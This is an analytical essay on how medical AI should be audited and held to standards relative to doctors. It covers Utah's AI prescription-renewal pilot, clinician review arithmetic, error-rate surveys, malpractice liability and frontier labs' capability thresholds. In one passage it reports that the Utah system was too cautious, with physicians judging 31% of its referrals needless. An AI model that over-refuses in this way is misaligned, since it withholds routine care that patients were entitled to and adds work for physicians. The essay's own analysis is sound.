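Device rules also do not cover every system. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In the US, Utah officials waived legal requirements so that an AI system could renew prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

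A new model version can make all earlier evidence out of date. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which was already old when the results came out, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment. For AI devices, the FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Other changes need one if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

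Before switching to a new version of an AI model, a hospital can run it on 1,000 stored cases and compare its answers with the current version's. If the two versions disagree on 40, physicians can review those 40 along with a random sample of the rest. The hospital should withhold some of the cases from the developer, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passed.

### Utah's prescription renewals

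Utah has published more than most about how it checks an AI system in use. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes how the state let the company Doctronic use AI in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine and answer a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The system also checks pharmacy records, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot change a dose or prescribe controlled drugs.

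The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review. The last column below gives the highest rate of serious errors still plausible if physicians found none. This is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, assuming one renewal per patient and reviewers who catch every serious error.

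| Stage | What physicians review | When | Highest plausible error rate if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision | Afterwards | 0.3% |
| All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | 3% per 100 cases reviewed |

Other accounts of the plan differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the first stage at 250 prescriptions per drug class, which would be a much larger check. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second stage will cover only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the differences.

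The monthly sample is the weakest part. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 is seriously wrong. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of that month's two errors. Over a year, that chance rises to 71%, but by then about 24 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. Physicians could find such errors sooner by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm, for example among patients who take blood thinners.

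Doctronic must log every decision point and report monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints and known harm to patients, with a random selection of case excerpts. The agreement's benchmarks include how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no minimum rate. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but a threshold fixed in advance would make it harder for anyone to explain away poor monthly results.

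### What physicians found in Utah

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases and often agreed with the system. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% comes from re-checking only renewals that the first physician had not approved, so the approval rate could only rise from 91%. If second physicians had reviewed all the recommended renewals and also approved 91%, the share approved by both would have been 91 + 91 − 97 = 85%. The 91% is the better choice for a single figure.

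In a slide presentation called *Healthcare AI*, Utah officials told the state's medical board that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which reviewers agree with each other is a useful human baseline, since two physicians would not agree on every renewal. Measuring it properly would take second opinions on a random sample of all the cases.

Another reason for caution is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal from the information the AI system had gathered. If the system missed a patient's new kidney disease, the physician might miss it too. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a full health record could add information such as laboratory results, allergies and notes from a recent hospital stay.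 It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share these records.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its physicians and the system as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". But a physician had approved every prescription, so the lack of reported incidents reflects the system and its reviewers together and is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone.

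The system's most common fault was being too cautious. When it passed a case to a physician on clinical grounds, the physician considered this overly cautious 31% of the time. State officials welcome such caution in a new system, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the 91% figure would describe an older version, and the renewals most in need of review would be those that the old version refused and the new one approves.

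Some changes so far came from experts' objections rather than the audit. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposed that patients on the blood thinner apixaban answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. An audit of a few hundred patients would probably not have revealed these dangers, because serious bleeding is too rare.

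ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October 2026, including one in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The renewal results are of little help in evaluating that pilot, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of drug, and a clinician has already made both when a patient asks for a renewal.

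### The review a new doctor receives

New doctors are checked differently. One route in the Utah Code lets doctors get a licence after 12 months of residency, the supervised hospital training that follows medical school, if they are still in residency. Senior doctors watch residents question and examine patients, and discuss with them decisions about many kinds of illness. After residency, no state reviewer reads a doctor's first 250 prescriptions, but pharmacists query some of them, and accredited hospitals review a sample of a new doctor's early work.

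Doctronic's system therefore gets more review per prescription than a newly independent doctor, but much less supervised practice beforehand. The first 250 patients average 1.3 per drug on the list, so physicians may review no renewals for many of the drugs before the system acts alone. Supervisors do not see a doctor prescribe every drug either, but they can expect a doctor who handles one blood thinner sensibly to take similar care with another. Nobody has yet shown how far that holds for this system. Utah officials are considering a "digital residency" for AI systems, modelled on medical training. It would be more convincing if it required a minimum number of reviewed cases for each group of drugs.

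### The clinician as a safeguard

The usual protection against AI errors is to have a clinician approve each output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in *The BMJ*, that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. They describe a specialist who sees a harmless cyst where an AI tool has flagged probable cancer on a thyroid scan. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she rejects it, she has to justify her decision and may be liable if the tool was right. They argue that requiring clinician approval moves responsibility from developers to doctors, who already lack time and cannot see how the tool reached its answer.

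Utah has tried to address liability. Its licensing division agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on Doctronic's AI renewals if they had no direct contact with the patient. The AI policy office also told Doctronic to drop a clause denying liability for malpractice and not to apply a damages cap that could be as low as $200. These changes put more of the responsibility on the company, but they do not help busy reviewers spot errors.

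Whether the reviewer helps depends on two rates. Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the clinician wrongly overrules. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

Suppose the clinician corrects half of the errors and overrules 3% of the correct answers.

| AI system's error rate | Errors left uncorrected | Errors the clinician adds | Error rate after review |
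|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The same clinician improves the weaker system and makes the stronger one worse, and experiments show a similar pattern. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors that cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results where people did better than the AI system, but adding a person made results worse where the AI system did better. Two of Emanuel's co-authors have financial interests in medical AI, but the meta-analysis is not their own work, and its findings are consistent with the laboratory trials in which doctors with GPT-4 rejected good advice.

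Officers in the Kenyan trial did much the same. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Since the panel rated only 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, in most of those 716 cases the officer must have failed to act on acceptable advice. The sample covers only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green signal to a dangerous plan.

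There is still a good case for having clinicians review the AI's decisions. Most of the evidence that AI systems do better alone comes from simulated patients, as Emanuel's group concedes. The error rates in the example also count all mistakes equally. If a system errs 2% of the time, review still reduces total harm when an uncorrected AI error is at least three times as bad as a needless override. That seems likely for drug renewals, where physicians who objected usually asked for more information. A needless request delays the renewal, but a wrong renewal could cause a haemorrhage.

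Clinicians may also know things that the system does not. The Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment. In its letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the board warns that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This argument strongly supports review by a physician who knows the patient, but gives much weaker support to review by one who approves a list of requests using the chatbot's notes. The state observes in its memorandum that many ordinary renewals already work roughly that way.

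Review also produces the data for an audit. Nobody would know how often physicians disagreed with Doctronic's system if they had not checked its first cases. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such pilots replace continuous human review with occasional review. The objection is strongest where regulators reduce the checks after a fixed number of patients, whatever the reviewers have found.

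The amount of human review can vary from case to case. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI system determined which ones a second radiologist would read. A prescription service could likewise review every prescription for blood thinners but only a sample of the renewals for hay fever tablets.

Any hospital that relies on clinicians to catch AI errors should measure how many they catch. It could slip test records with known answers into the clinicians' review queue, some with a planted AI mistake and some without. If the clinicians caught 30 of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate would probably lie between 45% and 74%. The records without mistakes would show how often clinicians overruled correct answers, and the hospital could use both rates to work out whether their review was reducing errors or adding to them.

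## Whether AI and clinicians should meet the same standard

A hospital that knows how often its doctors and its AI system err must still decide how many errors to allow each. Calling for "the same standard" doesn't settle this, because the phrase can refer to the number of errors, the way reviewers look for them, or the duty to give reasons. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), Erik Cornelisse, who co-wrote a commentary on medical AI in *Science*, argues that AI should face supervision and evaluation comparable to doctors'. A hospital could agree with him and still allow the AI half or twice as many errors as a doctor.

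| Demand | What it requires | A policy that meets this demand and not the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error limit | Both may err equally often, or cause equal expected harm | Allow both 10% errors, but review every AI answer and only complaints about doctors, and ask only doctors for reasons |
| Equal auditing | Reviewers search for and judge both sides' errors by the same procedure | Give the same blinded reviewers both sets of answers, but allow the AI 5% errors and doctors 10%, and ask only doctors for reasons |
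| Equal explanation | Both must give reasons that other people can question | Require reasons from both, but allow the AI fewer errors and review more of its answers |

### What staff and patients say they would accept

When a Copenhagen hospital began using an AI tool to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the tool got the first patient wrong. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) say they were surprised by how sceptical this made them. At a morning meeting, they asked the radiology department's staff, including secretaries, what error rate they would accept from human readers on this task, and then from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

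The tool would have failed both limits because its error rate in an outside validation was 13%. But human readers in controlled research had error rates of 10% to 14% on a similar task, so staff were asking AI to make fewer errors than trained people do.

The difference between the two limits is less certain than it looks. Lenskjold's team excluded a 45th person, who would accept an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. That answer may have been a mistake, but including it would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. A rough reconstruction from the published figures suggests the gap would then not be statistically significant (p about 0.07). Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

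Specialists elsewhere have also set high standards. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) received 632 responses from eye, skin and radiology specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand. For disease screening, 64.1% wanted AI to do better than the average specialist. For advice on a diagnosis, 80.1% wanted this, even though a specialist can reject advice. They may have thought that an adviser no better than themselves would be of little use, while an average screening tool could still reach more patients. Only 5% to 20% of each profession's members responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a later Australian survey, 30.3% of dermatologists said AI must match the best-performing dermatologist.

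Patients often find human mistakes easier to forgive. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Swedish hospital that was testing AI in breast screening. The women accepted mistakes by radiologists much more readily than mistakes by AI, because they saw making mistakes as human, while most expected medical technology to make none. Several heart patients in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* also said they would be more understanding of a doctor's error than of an AI's.

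The Swedish women also cared about the type of error. They would rather return for an unnecessary scan than have a cancer missed, a preference that a single percentage for all errors doesn't reflect. Many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do.

Larger groups of patients are divided on whether AI would make more errors than doctors. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36% of respondents thought AI would make fewer errors than doctors, 29% thought it would make more, and the rest were undecided. They agreed much more about responsibility, with 71% wanting the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI and 9% disagreeing.

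People may also answer differently when a survey makes them choose between complete services. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked patients with an eye disease to rank options that differed in several ways, including the error rate and whether anyone checked the result. Patients cared far more about those two features than about whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly minded whether the checker was human. Some still commented that hospitals shouldn't use AI at all. The rankings suggest that part of the demand for near-perfect AI comes from asking about AI's errors without mentioning the alternative, although these were different patients with a different disease.

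A hospital has good reason to use such surveys when deciding what to tell patients, or how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If a screening programme lost women's trust, some might stop attending, and more would die however accurate the AI was. But a hospital can't tell from a survey whether a 6.8% limit would harm fewer patients than an 11.3% limit, because that depends on what happens to patients when it rejects the AI.

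### The cost of a stricter limit

Rowe argues in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* that if the possibility of error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing health system too. He uses a loosely sourced estimate that 10% to 15% of diagnoses are wrong, but his argument requires only that doctors make a substantial number of mistakes, which is well established.

Suppose clinicians err on 10% of cases and an AI system errs on 8%, and the errors are equally serious. A hospital that allows AI an error rate of at most 5% would reject the system and keep relying on clinicians, who would make 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases instead of the AI's 800.

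This advantage disappears if the average AI error does at least 10/8 = 1.25 times as much harm as the average clinician error. At 1.5 times the harm, the AI's 800 errors are as bad as 1,200 clinician errors. To keep expected harm equal, a hospital would then set the AI's limit at 10% / 1.5, or about 6.7%. By the same reasoning, a 5% limit is right if the average AI error does twice as much harm. Anyone who proposes 5% should therefore be able to explain why the harm would be double or give another reason for the stricter limit.

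One such reason is that a strict limit could push developers to improve their systems. Suppose the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and the 5% limit leads the developer to spend a year reducing the system's error rate to 5% when it would otherwise have stopped at 8%. Waiting results in 200 extra errors that year but then prevents 300 a year, which makes up for the extra errors within eight months. If the developer would have reached 5% anyway, the hospital has gained nothing by waiting. If the developer never reaches 5%, patients suffer 200 extra errors every year.

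The hospital could instead adopt the 8% system and threaten to remove it unless it improves. That would avoid the first year's loss, but the developer might not believe the threat, because going back to clinicians would mean more errors. Competition from another developer would probably work better. The case for an equal limit is strongest where the AI is already better than current care and a strict limit is unlikely to speed up its improvement.

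### Unfamiliar errors and wide reach

AI can fail in ways that clinicians don't expect. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes an algorithm that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It classed patients with asthma as low-risk because, in its data, hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor would probably object on seeing "asthma" beside "low risk", but might not if shown only a risk score.

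This matters because other staff catch many mistakes before they do harm. If they catch half of the clinicians' 1,000 errors, 500 reach patients. If they catch only 30% of the AI's 800, 560 reach patients, so the AI does worse despite making fewer errors. Staff would need to catch at least 37.5% of the AI's errors for it to do as well as the clinicians. Unfamiliar errors could also be easier to catch, since a doctor may know exactly what the AI doesn't. Rowe makes this point but cites the Copenhagen survey, which measured opinions, not errors. The comparison of physicians and language models by Zöller and colleagues is better evidence, because physicians often named diseases that the models had missed.

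Two of the Swedish women worried that an AI's systematic mistakes could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. This is a serious argument for extra caution, since the same mistakes could occur at every hospital that uses the system. But requiring the AI to have a lower average error rate gives little protection against such mistakes.

The Oxford legal scholar Berz (2026) warns in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that AI could improve average accuracy while doing more harm to ethnic minorities or people with rare conditions. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to a group that was scarce in the AI's training data, and clinicians err on 10% of patients both inside and outside that group.

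| | Errors among the other 9,000 | Errors among the 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| AI system | 540 | 260 | 8% |
| AI system after improvement | 240 | 260 | 5% |

The improved system meets the 5% limit, but patients in the smaller group are still 2.6 times as likely to get a wrong answer as they would be with a clinician. A separate limit for each group would prevent this. The hospital could also let clinicians handle the smaller group and use the AI for everyone else, which would cut total errors from 1,000 to 640 even before the improvement.

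A further argument for strictness is that patients harmed by AI may have nobody to hold responsible. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, mentions an Alabama wrongful-death case involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the AI's error rate fell from 8% to 5%, fewer patients would be harmed, but those who were would find it just as hard to get redress. A more direct remedy would be to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, as the American Medical Association (AMA) proposes. Until the law requires this, a hospital could reasonably refuse a system whose developer accepts no responsibility, whatever the system's error rate.

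Uncertainty is a better reason for a stricter limit. If the 8% comes from a test of 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6% to 10.4%, so the AI could be slightly worse than the clinicians. The AI can also perform worse in practice than in the test. Berz cites research in which prediction models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A hospital could require the whole confidence interval to lie below the clinicians' 10%, and relax that requirement as it collects results from its own patients. This would be stricter on AI at first without assuming that AI errors are worse.

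### Patients who would otherwise get no care

Rowe also argues that the alternative to AI health advice is often no care at all. He reports that one in seven people in the UK now use a chatbot for health advice rather than see a GP, and that a quarter of them do so because of waiting times. For someone facing a long wait, a system that errs more often than a GP may still help.

That argument applies most clearly to the quarter who cite waiting times. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot that gives wrong advice 12% of the time, and GPs are wrong 10% of the time. The 2,500 who can't get an appointment would make the wrong decision 40% of the time without advice. (All three rates are invented.)

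| | Errors among the 2,500 without a GP | Errors among the other 7,500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1,000 | 750 | 1,750 |
| Chatbot for everyone | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Chatbot only for those without a GP | 300 | 750 | 1,050 |

Accepting a higher error rate from the chatbot than from a GP prevents 700 errors among people who have no GP, but adds 150 among people who could have seen one. The developer of a public chatbot can't easily keep the second group from using it, but could have it urge people to see a doctor when they can. Rowe mentions a finding that one in five people who use AI for health advice decided against consulting a professional because of a chatbot's advice. He takes this as a reason for better guidance, but it is also a reason not to assume that every user would otherwise have gone without care.

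Lenskjold and colleagues also argue for a looser limit, but because of staff shortages. In Copenhagen, the AI was meant to take over common, low-risk X-rays so that radiologists could spend more time on complex scans. They ask whether this might justify using a slightly less accurate machine, and conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error limit than humans if it maintains reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments. Patients as a whole could benefit from this trade. If a severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones, the weight used in the NOHARM test, preventing one severe error on a complex scan would make up for 24 mild errors on knee X-rays. But a hospital that relies on this argument should check that radiologists spend the saved hours on harder cases.

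The best objection to a looser limit is that it could make a shortage permanent. A health service that can use an AI system to cover for missing doctors has less reason to recruit them, and poorer areas may be left with the less accurate service. If the exemption expired after a few years, someone would at least have to check whether patients would still go without care if the system were withdrawn.

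### Equal auditing and heavier testing

Even if a hospital sets different error limits for AI and doctors, it needs to audit both equally to tell whether each has met its limit. Differences in record-keeping can bias an audit even when the reviewers are impartial. Suppose auditors can find 90% of the AI's errors from its logs, but only 60% of the doctors' errors from their notes. If the true error rates are 8% for the AI and 10% for the doctors, the measured rates would be 7.2% and 6.0%, so the AI would look worse despite making fewer errors. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI and the doctors assess the same sample of patients, then checking both sets of assessments against a later scan or follow-up.

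Equal auditing doesn't require the same amount of testing, however. A hospital can quickly run a model on 5,000 stored cases and record every answer. If the model errs on 8% of them, the 95% margin of error is less than one percentage point either way. A doctor might manage 100 of those cases in the time available, which gives a margin of about six points at an error rate of 10%. The model's results also apply to every copy of it, while a doctor's results apply mainly to that doctor.

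Doctors also have other evidence of their ability, including years of supervised work. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that a "locked" AI tool always gives the same result for the same X-ray and can't learn from its mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to test AI more heavily than doctors, even if both face the same error limit. Rowe complains that AI already faces more scrutiny than other NHS technology, and says that 70% of that technology has no documented safety assurance. That is a better reason to test the other technology than to test AI less.

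Heavier testing will uncover more AI errors, so the results need careful reporting. If a test of 5,000 cases finds 400 errors by the AI and a test of 100 finds 10 by a doctor, the AI has the lower error rate (8% versus 10%), but "400 errors" sounds more alarming. Testers may also search for rare cases that the AI gets wrong. This is a good way to find dangers, but the error rate on such cases doesn't show how the AI compares with doctors on ordinary patients. The hospital should keep those cases separate from the sample it uses to compare the two.

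### The duty to explain

A doctor who orders a scan can say why, and a colleague or patient can challenge the reason. Holm and colleagues explain why it is difficult for many AI systems to give such reasons. Engineers can trace every calculation between an X-ray and the answer, but the calculations may depend on image features that have no name in medicine. Berz, writing about diagnostic tools of this kind rather than chatbots, would have the software show which features of the patient drove the result, how uncertain the result is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

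Requiring explanations could reduce accuracy. If the system that errs 8% of the time can't provide explanations, rejecting it in favor of an alternative that errs 10% of the time means 200 more errors per 10,000 patients. But explanations can also prevent errors. Suppose an explainable system errs in 9% of cases, and doctors can use its explanations to catch a third of those errors. Errors would then reach 6% of patients, compared with 8% for the more accurate system if doctors caught none of its errors.

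Explanations don't always help, and Berz acknowledges that they can overwhelm doctors. A hospital can test whether they help by giving some doctors the AI's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations, then counting the wrong answers each group accepts. If the explanations make no difference, they are a weak reason to choose a less accurate system.

Patients may be entitled to some information even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Under English law, doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz argues that if a system is known to work less well for a particular group, patients in that group may have a right to be told. She is less sure that the duty applies when nobody has tested the system on the group. That distinction alone would give hospitals a reason not to test. Berz partly offsets this by suggesting that relying on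 a system for an untested group could itself be negligent.

### What a court compares

Negligence law sets no maximum error rate for doctors. English courts mainly use a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Whether a doctor misdiagnoses 2% or 15% of patients therefore does not determine whether the doctor was negligent in a particular case.

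For this reason, Berz argues, better average accuracy does not oblige a doctor to follow an AI system. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor on a particular patient. She thinks a doctor should have to justify rejecting the AI's advice only if regulators have approved the system, a body such as NICE (which issues guidance for the English health service) has endorsed it, and the doctor can make sense of its output. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* argues, less cautiously, that failing to use a high-performing AI could itself become a breach of duty. Berz also expects some uses of AI to become part of ordinary competence, so the two positions differ mainly on what would trigger the duty.

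Deciding what a court should compare the AI itself with is harder. Holm and colleagues reject a doctor as the comparator because the system reaches its answers differently, and an error that is obvious to a person may not be obvious by the system's logic. They also reject another AI system. Two systems might each identify 97% of patients with a cancer but miss different patients, so one system's success with a patient doesn't prove that the system that missed that patient was defective. They therefore dismiss an American proposal for a "reasonable computer" test.

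The second objection from Holm and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. Two good doctors also miss diagnoses in different patients, and courts deal with this by examining what the doctor did, not whether another doctor would have been right. An AI system has no such conduct to examine, but its developer and the hospital do. A court can ask whether they tested it on suitable patients, fixed known faults and replaced it when a better version became available. Holm and colleagues accept the last of these questions, since they say a hospital may be at fault for using an obsolete system.

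Such a case needs records. Berz discusses *Keefe*, in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. She thinks courts could take the same approach to a hospital that failed to keep an AI's outputs. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

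### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

In practice, AI may raise the standard that people apply to doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on 23 November on experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the main one presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the other a lung cancer. These are the results for the brain bleed:

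| What participants learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were about 17 points more likely to side with the patient when AI had found the bleed than when they heard nothing about AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". That explanation fits best when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. When both missed the bleed, participants who heard that the AI was rarely wrong may instead have concluded that this bleed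 was hard to see.

Jurors may reasonably blame a radiologist more for ignoring a correct warning, because the warning showed where to look. But they hear only about warnings that turned out to be right. In Berz's example, 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of every 1,000 women tested, about 98 are flagged, and only 9 of those have cancer. A radiologist who correctly dismissed the other 89 warnings would get no credit for them in court. If radiologists respond by following up every warning, most of the extra tests will be on healthy women.

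The experiment has limits, since real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Another study found a similar pattern for treatment decisions, including among doctors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected that advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

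| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Among the US public, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The German physicians also rated a non-standard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These differences are modest on a seven-point scale. Even the lowest average was above the midpoint, so participants on the whole did not consider it unreasonable to disagree with AI. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

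Doctors may be able to reduce the risk by changing how they work. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a newer study in which mock jurors blamed a radiologist less when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The first reading also gives the hospital an independent human answer for its audit, but reading twice takes more time. The AMA wants to protect doctors from liability when AI harms patients even though the doctor used it as intended. Complete protection would give doctors less reason to check the AI. Protecting only those who recorded why they followed or rejected its advice would keep that incentive.

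NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, in which patients are paid for unexpected harm without having to prove that anyone was negligent. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the advice of an AI system she believes is more accurate than a specialist. The advice is wrong and the patient is harmed, but the doctor has behaved much as her hospital told her to. AI could therefore make injured patients less likely to be compensated, even if it reduces errors.

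In the running example, suppose every error harms a patient and courts would find negligence in 100 of the clinicians' 1,000 errors. With the AI, doctors might be negligent only in the 20 cases where its mistake was obvious. The number of harmed patients would fall by a fifth, to 800, but the number who could win compensation from a doctor would fall by four-fifths, to 20. Patients could try suing the developer under product liability law, which doesn't require proof of negligence. But Holm and colleagues note that some countries may not count software as a product, and that an occasional error does not make a system defective.

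New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme since 1974. Patients can't sue for damages, but they can claim for a treatment injury that wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment. The main objection to such schemes is cost. In the example, the number of patients with a claim would rise from 20 to as many as 800. Critics also say that doctors and companies have less reason to be careful when nobody is found at fault. Holm and colleagues suggest that AI developers could help pay for the fund, and that the fund could recover money from them when poor design caused the harm. Berz is more cautious and would consider no-fault schemes for defined areas where it isn't feasible to work out who was responsible.

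A no-fault scheme would still need a rule about which outcomes count as unexpected. If a hospital knows that its AI misses 8% of cases, a developer might argue that a miss is an ordinary consequence of using it. The fund should apply the same rule to errors by doctors and AI. Otherwise, a patient's compensation for the same missed clot would depend on whether a doctor or an AI read the scan.

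## Expert baselines in tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers of frontier models test them against experts to find out whether they are dangerous, whereas a hospital tests a model against its doctors to find out whether it is good enough to use. A model that can fix a failed laboratory experiment as well as a specialist can would help honest researchers, but it might also help somebody make a weapon they lack the skill to make alone.

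A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. If a model does as well as specialists on a relevant test, its developer may block more requests, monitor users more closely or protect the model better against theft.

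### Human expertise in three companies' rules

The largest American developers publish the capability levels at which they would strengthen their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one such level if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High level for biology and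 chemistry as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices.

| Developer and subject | People whose ability defines the level | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | The model helps them significantly |
| Anthropic, new weapons | World-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds | Compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 |
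| Anthropic, AI research | All of its own research scientists and engineers | The model costs at most about five times as much |
| OpenAI, known weapons | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI research | A mid-career research engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher | Compared with the researchers' output in 2024 |
| Google, weapons | Attackers with low to medium resources | Compared with a world without generative AI |
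| Google, AI research | Any team of Google researchers working to improve AI | The model costs about the same |

(Anthropic and Google each have a second way to reach a level for AI research, based on how fast AI progress is speeding up.)

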